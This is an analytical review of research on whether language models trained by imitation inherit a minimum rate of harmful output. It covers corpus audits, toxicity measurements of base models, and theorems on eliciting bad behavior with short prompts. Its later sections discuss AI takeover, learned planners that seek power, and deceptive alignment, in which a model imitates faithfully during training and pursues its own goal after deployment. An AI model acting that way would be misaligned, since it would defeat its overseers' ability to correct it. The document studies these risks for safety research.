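Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built a search engine for the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb. The search engine covers about 1.5 terabytes of text and answers most queries in well under a second. They tested it with a dictionary of slurs and insults. Exact-phrase searches returned an average of about 7,600 hits per term for the 53 German terms, and about the same for the 75 French terms.

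These numbers don't measure how common harmful text is, because the researchers didn't check how many of the hits were harmful. The top results for *Halt die Fresse*, roughly "shut your trap", include a page of translations and a band's souvenir mug. In a similar English corpus, the top results for "vaccines cause autism" include several pages that deny the claim.

A search engine could still help auditors find harmful planning content, because it covers every document in the dataset. Suppose a bomb-making manual appears on 100 pages out of a billion. A random sample of a million pages has only about a 10% chance of containing a copy. Searching for a distinctive sentence from the manual would find all the exact copies, but the auditor would need to have the manual first.

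### Languages other than English

The most striking figures come from Chinese web text. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call pollution, meaning pornography, gambling, online games, video sites and garbled phrases. They sampled documents, extracted the most frequent character strings, and used a language model with web search results to sort these strings into categories. The table shows the results for six releases of Common Crawl.

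| Year | All pollution | Adult content | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.4% | 24.7% | 5.3% |
| 2022 | 61.9% | 54.5% | 1.1% |
| 2023 | 62.9% | 55.9% | 0.5% |
| 2024 | 34.8% | 28.0% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 38.0% | 30.5% | 0.7% |
| 2026 | 79.5% | 68.7% | 0.2% |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the percentages only over tokens with at least three Chinese characters. This leaves out much of the ordinary vocabulary, since common Chinese words mostly have one or two, so the percentages don't mean that four fifths of Chinese web text is spam. Still, the measured share nearly halved between 2023 and 2024 and more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, so an audit of one release may be a poor guide to the next.

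The audit also covered the Chinese text in eleven published corpora. Pollution ranged from 83% in OSCAR, a lightly filtered multilingual collection, to 0.5% in WuDao, and was below 1% in five of the eleven. Cleaning evidently removes most of this material. The audit has no category for violence, fraud or manipulation, so it does not estimate the amount of harmful planning content in Chinese.

*ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) describes a filtered Chinese corpus in which 97.41% of the documents have a toxicity score of exactly zero. Its developers treat only scores above 0.99 as toxic, so the toxic share is at most 2.59% and probably much lower. The score measures toxic language in general, as in the English audits.

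*Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) covers out-of-copyright books and other texts in French and Italian, along with American books and newspapers. A language model rated each text for five kinds of toxicity, and at most 3% of the texts in any collection received the highest rating. The category for violence and abuse had higher rates than the other four, but the models tested were highly sensitive to any description of a violent event. Old newspapers contain many such descriptions, usually in news reports of murders and battles.

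## The argument that imitation sets a minimum rate of harm

Even the lowest of these estimates, one document in 2,600, would leave more than a million documents that promote or teach crime in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. A simple argument leads from there to a floor, a rate of dangerous behavior below which a system trained by imitation supposedly cannot fall:

1. Part of the pretraining corpus is harmful planning content.
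2. A well-trained base model produces each kind of text about as often as the corpus contains it.
3. In ordinary use, harmful continuations keep some of this probability.
4. Post-training does not remove it.

The audits support the first premise, although the exact share is uncertain. Mendu and colleagues, for example, labeled 0.8% of Common Crawl pages toxic for illegal activities.

The second premise is roughly right at best. Calibration is too weak a property to establish it. The loss also puts surprisingly little pressure on the harmful share. Suppose a model is perfect except that it produces harmful documents a tenth as often as they occur in the corpus, 0.08% of the time instead of 0.8%. Its average loss per document rises by only

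0.008 × ln(0.008/0.0008) + 0.992 × ln(0.992/0.9992) ≈ 0.011

This is roughly the penalty for a single token to which the model assigned a 99% probability, and a typical document has hundreds of tokens. A model's estimate of this share could therefore be well above or below the true value while its loss was still excellent.

The fourth premise is a claim about experiments on post-trained models. One reason to doubt it, given by Kalai and colleagues, is that post-training already reduces some of the errors, such as conspiracy theories, that base models copy from bad data. Most of the argument's problems, though, are in the third premise.

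### Three claims that share one name

People who write about a floor may mean any of these:

- **Non-zero probability:** the model gives every possible text some probability, however small.
- **Corpus share:** without a prompt, the model produces harmful text as often as the corpus contains it.
- **Minimum in use:** when people actually use the system, its rate of harmful behavior cannot fall below some positive number.

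Nearly all language models give every text a non-zero probability, because the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. But we can learn almost nothing about risk from this. As Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a model with this property must sometimes produce false statements, but they will be rare if their total probability is small. A particular plan of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10^−600, so nobody will ever see it. Operators can also exclude the least likely tokens at each step, which makes many texts impossible.

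The corpus-share claim follows from the first two premises, to the extent that the second holds. It describes a base model that generates text without a prompt. People use these systems with prompts, and measurements of real base models usually start from one too.

Only a minimum in use would make dangerous behavior unavoidable in practice, and it doesn't follow from the corpus share.

### What a context does to the rate

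Suppose every document is either harmful or harmless, and 0.8% are harmful. Before the model has seen any text, the odds that it is continuing a harmful document are 0.008 to 0.992, or about 1 to 124. Bayes' rule gives the odds once there is some context:

odds after the context = odds before × (probability of the context in harmful documents / probability of the context in harmless documents)

If the context is 100 times more likely in harmful documents than in others, the odds rise to 0.81 to 1, which is a probability of 0.81/1.81, or 45%.

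| How much likelier the context is in harmful documents | Chance that the document is harmful |
|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 98.8% |
| 100 times | 45% |
| Equally likely | 0.8% |
| 100 times less likely | 0.008% |
| 10,000 times less likely | 0.00008% |

A half-written post on a forum for stolen credit cards might rank near the top of the table, and a homework question about rivers near the bottom. An ideal imitator trained on the same corpus would reproduce the rate of harm for each.

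The conditional rates still average exactly 0.8% if each opening in the corpus is weighted by how often it occurs. But users don't draw their prompts from the corpus. Suppose 999 in 1,000 conversations start from a context that is 100 times less likely in harmful documents than in other documents, and the remaining one starts from a context that is 100 times more likely. The overall rate is then 0.053%, and that one conversation accounts for 85% of it. If one conversation in ten started from the second kind of context, the overall rate would be about 4.5%, well above the corpus share.

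To establish a minimum rate of harm when the model is in use, the argument would have to show that ordinary contexts can lower the probability of a harmful continuation only by a limited amount. Bayes' rule sets no such limit. For example, if each sentence of a conversation is half as likely in harmful documents as in harmless ones, ten sentences lower the rate from 0.8% to 0.0008%, and ten more lower it by another factor of a thousand.

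Some harmful text is an exception, because its authors wrote it to look harmless. A fraudulent letter from a "bank" may read like a real one until the last paragraph, so the earlier paragraphs hardly change the odds that it is fraudulent. Given such an opening, an imitator would turn to fraud about as often as letters of this type do in its corpus. A minimum rate of harm seems most plausible to me here, but it would cover only some kinds of harm and would depend on how often people use a model to continue such letters.

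The share of harmful documents in pretraining data is also at best a rough starting point for estimating the share of harmful actions, because an AI agent doing a task such as booking flights works with text unlike most web pages.

### How little context a rare behavior needs

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the same reasoning into a theorem. They write the distribution of a model's text as a mixture of two components:

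P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

Here P₋ is the component that is badly behaved with respect to some behavior, P₊ is the well-behaved component, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Each sentence has a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good), and the average score of P₋ must be at or below some negative number γ after any prompt. β is a lower limit on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence per sentence between the two components, which measures how distinguishable they are.

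Under these assumptions, there is always a context after which the whole model behaves almost as badly as P₋, with an average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most

(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

The weight α appears in the limit only inside a logarithm, because the effect of evidence on the odds grows exponentially with the length of the context. Cutting α a hundredfold adds ln(100)/β sentences to the limit. Wolf and colleagues estimate that β is between 5 and 20, which makes the increase between 0.2 and 0.9 of a sentence.

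Estimates of ln(1/α) range from 18 to 30, so α is between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. In one experiment with Llama 2 13B Chat, a post-trained model from Meta, the fitted values implied that about three sentences would be enough to change the model's behavior, and it did change at about that length. A protective instruction placed before the conversation delayed the change by about one sentence. The benefit of sampling several answers and keeping the best one grows only logarithmically with the number of samples, and 100 samples raise the limit by 0.2 to 0.9 of a sentence.

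These numbers come from two behaviors, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so they may not carry over to violence or fraud. They also apply to post-trained models. For the pretrained model, the estimated β was about five times smaller, and a hundredfold cut in α would add roughly one to five sentences. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier to separate from the rest, which would make it easier to bring out.

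The theorem is about the worst possible context, and ordinary users may never write anything like it. In ordinary contexts, a smaller α helps a great deal. The table shows the results of Bayes' rule before and after a hundredfold cut in the harmful share.

| How much likelier the context is in harmful documents | Harmful share 0.8% | Harmful share 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 98.8% | 44% |
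| 100 times | 45% | 0.8% |
| Equally likely | 0.8% | 0.008% |
| 100 times less likely | 0.008% | 0.00008% |

Reducing the share of harmful content in pretraining data lowers the rate of harmful behavior almost proportionally where that rate is already low. It helps much less when the context strongly favors harmful behavior, and someone looking for such a context can usually make it longer. Wolf and colleagues' result is therefore a concern for deliberate misuse, but it doesn't set a minimum rate of accidental harm.

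### Is a model really a mixture?

It is easy to write a model's distribution as a mixture by dividing the training sources into two groups, each of which gives one component. The argument's more demanding assumptions are that the components stay distinguishable however long the text gets, and that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt.

Wolf and colleagues discuss several weaknesses in their work. There is no natural way to extract the true components from a model, so they used models fine-tuned to show a certain behavior as stand-ins. Their framework assumes that every sentence has a correct score, but people disagree about scores, and a harmful plan can consist entirely of sentences that look harmless individually. They also show that the logarithmic formula may not hold if the gap between components shrinks as the text grows, because the required length can then depend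 on α in other ways.

A sceptic can add that post-training may do more than reweight two fixed components. It can teach a model to refuse after a harmful context, even though harmful documents rarely continue with a refusal. If the refusals were fully reliable, no component would stay bad after every prompt, and the theorem would not apply. Wolf and colleagues support the mixture picture with their finding that Llama's internal representations cluster by good and bad behavior, and with the many users who have got chatbots to adopt a malicious persona. I would treat the mixture as a useful approximation but put little trust in its exact numbers.

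### A proven minimum for false statements

For one kind of error, Kalai and Vempala did prove a lower bound on a rate. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a certain person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. They assume ideal training data in which every document contains at most one such fact and all of them are true. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Some facts appear only once in the training data. By a classic statistical estimate, their share of the data is close to the chance that the next document would contain a fact the model has never seen.
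2. A calibrated model has to give at least about this much probability to statements that were not in its training data.
3. Since the facts are arbitrary, the model can't tell which of the unseen statements are true.
4. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

For data that meet their conditions, with n training documents, the following bound holds with at least 99% probability:

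rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. The theorem sets no such minimum for article titles, which usually appear many times, or for arithmetic, which follows rules. It also assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others.

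*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, distinguishes two consequences of this result: falsehoods are unavoidable once the share of unseen facts exceeds a small error term, and their rate is roughly equal to that share. However, the formula doesn't reliably predict a particular model's rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) treated the bound as an equation, fitted it to experiments, and found that the coefficients varied a lot with the model and the data.

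### Could a similar proof work for harmful acts?

In principle, yes. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, generalize the bound to any set of texts that someone chooses to call errors, so one could put harmful texts in that set. Their bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts / number of errors) − miscalibration

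The misclassification rate comes from a hypothetical test in which half the items are valid training texts, half are random errors, and the model's own probabilities are used to tell them apart. A model that does badly on this test must also generate errors.

The bound probably sets no useful minimum for harm. Kalai and colleagues expect low error rates for patterns that a model can learn, such as politeness. Harmfulness also seems to be a learnable pattern, unlike a stranger's birthday, because GPT-4o could recognize most of Mendu and colleagues' toxic pages about illegal activities.

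The ratio of acceptable to unacceptable replies in the middle of the formula is an even bigger problem. For a question about someone's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the ratio is close to zero. For almost any prompt, though, harmless replies outnumber harmful ones, so the ratio is greater than 1. The bound is then positive only if the model's probabilities distinguish harmful from harmless text less accurately than a coin flip would.

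The proof also assumes training data without any errors, and the falsehoods arise because the model has to generalize beyond that data. The argument about harmful planning content is instead that models copy what is in their training data. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and mention it as a further cause of errors, but they don't prove anything about it.

A closer parallel is harm that depends on information the model lacks. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes how this can happen even when every demonstration is harmless. For example, a model might be trained on the messages of a pharmacist who checks each patient's file before recommending a dose, but the messages don't include the file. The model learns to recommend doses as confidently as the pharmacist and to ask questions as rarely, so in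 effect it guesses what the file contains and acts as if it had read it. A minimum rate of harmful errors is plausible here for a pure imitator, and removing malicious text from the corpus would not lower it. Imitators may therefore be less safe than the people they imitate.

A model can avoid this minimum, just as it can avoid the one for false statements. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Such a program is badly calibrated, since people don't write that way, but it shows that the minimum applies only to calibrated models. The model in the pharmacy could likewise ask for the file or decline. Kalai and colleagues even write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated. A minimum derived from calibration would therefore apply to base models, and developers could lower it by giving up some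 calibration in post-training.

The nearest existing proof about harmful output, in *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026), has a different form. It concerns a learner that sees an endless stream of strings, each labeled as belonging to a target language or a harmful one. The two languages can overlap. From some point on, the learner must produce only new strings that are in the target language and not the harmful one.

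An algorithm that always succeeds exists when there is no harmful language. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that the safe version is at least as hard as identifying an unknown language from examples, which is impossible in general. A safe generator has to stop when there are no safe strings left. An observer could use when it stops to determine whether one language contains another, which would be enough to identify the unknown language.

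The result assumes an adversary who chooses the languages and the order of the examples, and it involves no probabilities, so it gives no rate of harmful output. A system that always declined to answer would never produce a harmful string, but it would fail the task, which requires safe strings whenever there are infinitely many. The result shows that no system can be guaranteed to be both useful and safe in every case.

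### How small rates add up

A very low rate can still matter if a system acts often enough. If each action has the same independent probability p of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful event in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of actions | Rate of one in a million | Rate of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.3% |
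| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 63% |

At the 0.008% rate from the earlier example, 10,000 actions would give a 55% chance of at least one harmful action. This reasoning doesn't require a minimum rate, because it applies to any rate above zero, whatever its cause. A developer who lowers the rate a thousandfold greatly reduces the risk at any given scale.

Real queries differ in how likely they are to cause harm. To find the chance that at least one does, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, multiply together each query's chance of causing no harm and subtract the product from 1. They note that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of finding a behavior that occurs once in a million. To be 95% confident that the rate is below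 one in a million, a developer would need about three million test queries in a row without an incident.

Jones and colleagues tried to get around this by estimating, for each test query, how likely the model is to respond harmfully, even if it refuses almost every time. Much of the risk comes from the few riskiest queries, and the probability for the riskiest one grows fairly regularly as the number of queries increases. They tested the method on two Claude models and the corresponding base models, using requests for instructions on dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries resemble the ones people will send, and a different test set can change the forecast.

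Rare behaviors also take a lot of compute to study. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding transcripts in which a model shows a given behavior as it would in normal use. No earlier training method did better than a simple baseline, which samples from the model until the behavior appears and then fine-tunes a copy on the examples. For a behavior with a rate of one in a million, the baseline needs a million samples on average to find each example.

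The 63% figure also depends on the actions being independent. Suppose a company runs the same model in a million identical situations, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that the model always misbehaves in that situation. The average rate per action is still one in a million, but the chance of any harm is now one in a million instead of 63%, and if harm does occur, it occurs a million times.

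## How often models without safety training produce harmful text

If a base model reproduces the mix of text it was trained on, its unprompted output should be harmful about as often as its training text. The closest test so far, in *Scaling Language Models*, classified 0.8% of the training text for DeepMind's Gopher models as toxic, compared with 0.4% to 0.6% of the text the models generated. That test measured rude and disrespectful language, and no published measurement found so far covers how often a base model writes harmful planning content unprompted. Several studies report rates for prompted text, but those rates depend heavily on the prompt.

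### Text generated without a prompt

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) designed the test that most later work copies. They prompted GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of the model CTRL with only the marker that opens a text. They drew 10,000 passages of up to 20 tokens from each and scored them with Perspective API, counting a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. For every model, the highest score in a batch of 100 passages averaged more than 0.5.

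For GPT-2, 33% of batches of 25 passages contained at least one toxic passage. If the passages are independent, about 1.6% of them were toxic, since 1 − (1 − 0.016)^25 ≈ 0.33. Gehman and colleagues also scored GPT-2's training corpus, WebText, and found that 4.3% of its documents were toxic. GPT-1, which was trained on novels and other books, needed fewer passages than the other models to reach high toxicity scores, and 9.1% of a sample of sentences from its corpus were toxic. CTRL's toxicity scores were much lower when it was set to write in the style of Wikipedia.

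In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) ran the same test on a model they had trained on C4. The table shows their result, converted in the same way. It also includes the largest Gopher model, for which DeepMind counted toxic passages directly.

| Model and corpus | Toxic share of training text | Toxic share of unprompted output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WebText | 4.3% | About 1.6% |
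| Welbl and colleagues' model, C4 | 0.6% | About 0.7% |
| Gopher 280B, MassiveText | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The share of toxic documents is seven times higher in WebText than in C4, but GPT-2's output was only a little more than twice as toxic as that of the C4 model. Output toxicity therefore seems to rise with corpus toxicity, but less than proportionally. The models also differ in size and design, and the corpus figures are based on whole documents, while the output figures are based on 20-token passages. Welbl and colleagues warn that 20 tokens are often too few to judge toxicity, and that cutting a word short can leave a fragment that the detector mistakes for an insult.

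DeepMind's test avoids some of these problems. It used passages of up to 100 tokens, dropped incomplete sentences, and drew 25,000 passages from each of six models. A rate of 0.4% means about 100 toxic passages, so chance alone can't explain the gap from the training text's 0.8%. However, DeepMind also reports results for batches of 25, which imply higher rates of about 0.65% for the largest model and 0.8% to 0.9% for the four smallest. Depending on the statistic, the Gopher models' rate was either half that of their training text or about equal to it.

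The sampling method may also have lowered the rates. All three tests used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens, in this case enough to cover 90% of the probability. Xu, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Leashing the Inner Demons* that GPT-2 Large's toxicity after ordinary story prompts began to rise only when they kept more than about 90%. Toxic words were apparently concentrated among the less likely tokens that this method discards. A model that matched its corpus perfectly could therefore produce toxic text less often than it appears in the corpus.

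Xu and colleagues concluded that models amplify toxicity. GPT-2 Large's stories averaged about 0.21 for toxicity, compared with 0.133 for WebText samples of similar length. They suggest that GPT-2 spreads its probability too evenly and so draws rare toxic words too often. But the stories still averaged 0.22 when sampling was limited to the ten most likely tokens at each step, so rare words can't explain most of the gap. A more likely cause is that stories score higher than the average web page, whether a person or a model writes them. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues would have had to score human stories written for the same prompts.

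### How much the opening matters

Gehman and colleagues released 100,000 prompts, each the first half of a sentence from a web page. They chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale and had the models continue each prompt 25 times. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and 48% of the non-toxic ones.

The 48% figure is the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, so the rate per attempt could be as low as 2.6%. More than a third of the non-toxic prompts must also be the openings of toxic sentences, because half of the chosen sentences were toxic as a whole but only 22% of the prompts were.

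Later tests of larger models confirmed that toxic prompts lead to toxic continuations. *OPT* (2022) found this for Meta's OPT-175B, OpenAI's Davinci and Google's PaLM. In DeepMind's test of its Gopher models, continuations were generally less toxic than the prompts, but larger models matched the prompt's tone more closely than smaller ones, as the Bayes calculation in the previous section predicts for better imitators.

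The opening words of a prompt can also lower the rate of harmful text. When DeepMind began the prompt with a description of a respectful and polite assistant, toxicity no longer rose with model size. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that putting Wikipedia's web address before the text reduced the average toxicity of a standard base model's output.

Removing unlikely tokens during sampling can make a model look safer on one set of prompts and more dangerous on another. Xu and colleagues found that it made GPT-2's continuations more toxic when the prompt was already toxic, because toxic words were then among the likely ones.

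### HAVOC: continuing harmful web pages

Mendu and colleagues built a broader test, HAVOC, from the pages in their corpus audit. They extracted 10,376 snippets related to the audit's five harms and prompted a language model to split each snippet into an opening and an ending at the point that would maximize the risk of a toxic continuation.

Six base models (three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, two of Meta's Llama 3.2, and Mistral 7B) then continued each opening for 200 tokens, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. GPT-4o labeled each opening first alone and then with its continuation. The table shows how often the completed text was toxic, averaged over the six models. The column headings follow Mendu and colleagues' definitions.

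| Harm | Safe openings | Safe or topical openings | Toxic openings | All openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 1.0% | 7.3% | 64.8% | 3.7% |
| Illegal activities | 2.0% | 10.5% | 73.8% | 5.5% |
| Any of the five harms | 9.6% | 12.3% | 76.2% | 26.8% |

The first two columns both include safe openings, so the columns can't be added up. By these definitions, the second and third columns together cover every opening, so the total should lie between their rates. It does in the bottom row, but for hate and violence the total of 3.7% is lower than both. The rates for individual harms must therefore use a narrower group, probably topical openings alone. If the bottom row also uses that group, its total of 26.8% implies that 23% to 26% of the openings were toxic. If it follows the stated definition, the figure is 23%. The total mostly reflects how many toxic openings were chosen, and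 with twice as many it would have been above 40%.

The 76% figure shows how rarely a continuation changed the character of the text, not how often models added something harmful. GPT-4o judged the opening and continuation together, so a toxic opening followed by a harmless sentence could still count. In one exception, a Gemma model followed the advice about the faked pregnancy test with a warning about the damage it could do, and GPT-4o changed the label from toxic to topical.

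Some of the other labels look doubtful. After a passage claiming that microwave ovens cause cancer, a Gemma model wrote an irrelevant sentence about European women being reserved, and GPT-4o labeled the result toxic.

The 9.6% for safe openings can't be compared directly with the 2% to 4% of web pages that Mendu and colleagues labeled toxic, because HAVOC's openings come from pages about harmful subjects and stop where harm is most likely to follow. The people who wrote those pages may have gone on to write something harmful even more often than the models did, so the comparison doesn't show that models are more harmful than their data. Greedy decoding also hides the model's probabilities because it always picks the most likely next word. If a harmful next word has a probability of 40% and a harmless one 60%, it always picks the harmless word, and if the numbers are reversed, it always picks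 the harmful one.

GPT-4o labeled the web pages, the openings and the completed texts using the same instructions. Because it confuses news reports with endorsements, its errors can affect both the selection of snippets and the results. Mendu and colleagues had the original ending of every snippet, so they could have compared people's endings with the models' for the same openings, but they report rates only for the models.

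### Harmful plans and requests

Some recent tests come closer to measuring harmful planning because they use requests for dangerous help instead of counting offensive words. Maini and colleagues released a set of unsafe prompts for base models to complete, and their standard base model gave harmful completions for 44% of them. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) used the same set on a different base model and measured 9.9%, so there is no single rate for base models even on one set of prompts. Both projects also trained models on pretraining text with added safety material, which cut the rates to 11% and 1.0% respectively.

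Base models also refuse some requests. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the base models tested refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. Recent base models may have learned this from chatbot conversations posted online. In the comments, the post's author adds a result for Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, an older open corpus. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only named a user and an assistant. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful, detailed and polite assistant, though some of those refusals were incompetent.

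A low rate of harm can also come from a lack of capability. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model appeared to refuse all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. A judge model rated 96% of these refusals as low quality, and the untuned model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless prompts. It mostly couldn't write usable Hausa, so the test shows little about its tendency to cause harm.

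Other tests use models that have had some post-training but no safety training. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4o to answer every request, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 7% of its answers on a set of test questions were misaligned. The misaligned answers were of a few narrow kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* extends such testing to agentic tasks, again with models trained to be helpful. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests base models but has them choose between given actions, so it doesn't show how often they would propose a harmful one themselves.

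### An experiment that would settle the comparison

To test the corpus-share claim for harmful planning, researchers would need a base model whose training data is public, such as Olmo 3. They could proceed as follows:

1. Draw random passages from the training data, counting repeated documents as often as the model saw them.
2. Generate the same number of passages from the opening marker alone, at a temperature of 1 and without discarding unlikely tokens.
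3. Match the two sets for length and position in the document, mix them, and label them for harmful planning without revealing which are which.
4. Have experts check all the flagged passages and a random sample of the rest, separately for each set.

The last step matters because a detector can be less accurate on generated text than on web text. When Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective API by hand, they agreed with it on 88% of web documents but only 80% of passages generated by GPT-2.

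If the true rates were 0.8% in the corpus and 0.4% in the output, about 8,000 passages from each would give researchers a 90% chance of detecting the difference, ignoring labeling errors. At rates of 0.04% and 0.02%, they would need about 160,000 from each for the same chance.

Generating that many is feasible. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts from 16 open models, using neutral openings such as "Actually," and no chat formatting. They sorted the texts by topic rather than harm, and all the models had been post-trained. Still, the results show that such output can differ greatly from ordinary web text. More than half of what OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote was programming or mathematics. Less than 0.2% concerned law, although Kwon and Zou note that these models are not necessarily worse than the others at legal tasks.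 A low rate of unprompted harmful planning would likewise be weak evidence that a model can't plan harm when asked.

In a second comparison, researchers could hold random documents out of the pretraining data, cut each at a random point, and have the model continue it. They would then label both the model's continuations and the original ones for harm. This would show whether a base model is more or less harmful than the people it imitates when both start from the same words. Holding the documents out of training would keep the model from repeating endings it had memorized.

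## Whether imitators stay as safe as the people they imitate

According to the argument for a minimum rate of dangerous behavior, a model that imitates people inherits their misbehavior. The same reasoning suggests a maximum, because a model that behaves as people do should be no more dangerous than they are. Most people never kill or defraud anyone, and no one has caused human extinction. A model could still exceed that maximum if it imitates people imperfectly, or if its training data is a poor record of how they behave.

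### Cohen and Hutter's argument

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the ceiling for the worst possible outcome, human extinction. Their argument goes like this:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few humans who did so would accept human extinction.
3. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human.
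4. An advanced imitator probably imitates humans well, so it very likely wouldn't do this.

This does not rule out lesser harms, since people do commit murder and fraud. It also applies only to systems trained purely to imitate. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planners trained on rewards much more dangerous, and they want regulators to treat the two differently.

In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a commenter named Matthew objected to the first step. He argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, so we can't learn from history what people would do with that ability. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, supposing they could get and spend it. Another commenter replied that people value extra wealth less as they get richer, that they usually gain power gradually, and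 that a good imitator would share these traits. Matthew also expected imitators to be safe, but only because he doubted they would become powerful enough to take over.

The disagreement is about how often people seize total control given the situation they are in. The historical record gives that rate only for situations people have faced. An AI system that could run thousands of copies of itself would be in a situation no person has faced, so it would have no human rate to copy. The second step still applies there, but it depends on a judgment about human motives, which is weaker evidence than a historical record.

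### Learned planning

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper is about a different worry, that training a system to imitate might produce a planner with its own goals.

People plan, so a system that predicts their decisions well has probably learned something like planning. In the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger worries that the system might learn a slightly wrong version. A shopkeeper who wants to raise sales, for example, looks only a few months ahead and stops when business is good enough. A training method that favors simple explanations might leave out these limits, because "maximize sales" is simpler than "try to raise sales as a person would". A planner without these limits could seek money and power to make success more certain.

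Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would rule out a model that treats people as perfect planners. Even very thorough human effort, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of a result. A model could still fit the data by treating people as perfect planners only in the few contexts where their recorded actions happened to be optimal, but it would be more complicated than a model that uses one rule for all contexts. And if a small change to the model would improve its predictions, training will probably make that change.

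This reply is most convincing for a fully trained imitator. A network might learn to plan in general before it learns the human limits, and it could be dangerous until it learns them. The data also has to include enough situations where limited and unlimited planners would act differently. Krueger himself was unsure how serious the problem is, and he noted that a rough imitation of human planning may be good enough.

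### Goal-directed subroutines

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what information to acquire. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for imitators. A very good predictor of human behavior might contain a subroutine that directs its attention and has accurate prediction as its goal. Control over the world's resources would help with almost any goal, including that one.

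They reply that this subroutine would have no reason to believe it can affect the world. Its choices have only ever changed the calculation of a prediction, so the simplest theory of their consequences covers only that calculation. The subroutine may know a great deal about Earth and its computers, but to plan a takeover it would also need a theory of how its own choices change one of those computers, and nothing in its experience would have required one.

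Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from goals to actions must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but distinguish between computing a plan and carrying it out. A subroutine might work out which emails and payments would get a batch of computers manufactured, but nothing happens until something sends the emails and makes the payments.

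In today's AI agents, software often sends the emails that a model writes. The agent's safety then depends on whether its plan is one that a person would have made, and so on how accurately the model imitates people. The argument from simplicity may also be weaker for language models, because their training data contains many explanations of how such models run and what happens to their output.

### Deceptive alignment

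Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A deceptively aligned system pursues a goal other than the one its training rewards, but knows enough about the training to look better than it is. In the case of imitation, a planner inside the network would imitate people perfectly during training so that training wouldn't change it, then pursue its own goal after deployment.

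Cohen and Hutter make two main objections. First, the planner would need to believe that it exists on a computer on Earth, that its output affects how training changes it, and that its output will later affect the world. They argue that an imitator's training gives it no need for these beliefs. Second, the planner couldn't protect itself from being changed by training. Some other part of the network has to work out what a person would do, and during training the planner's only useful job is to approve that part's answer every time, which requires no planning. Each training step adjusts the whole network to predict better, so training should gradually reduce the planner to a fixed "yes" or use its parameters to improve predictions.

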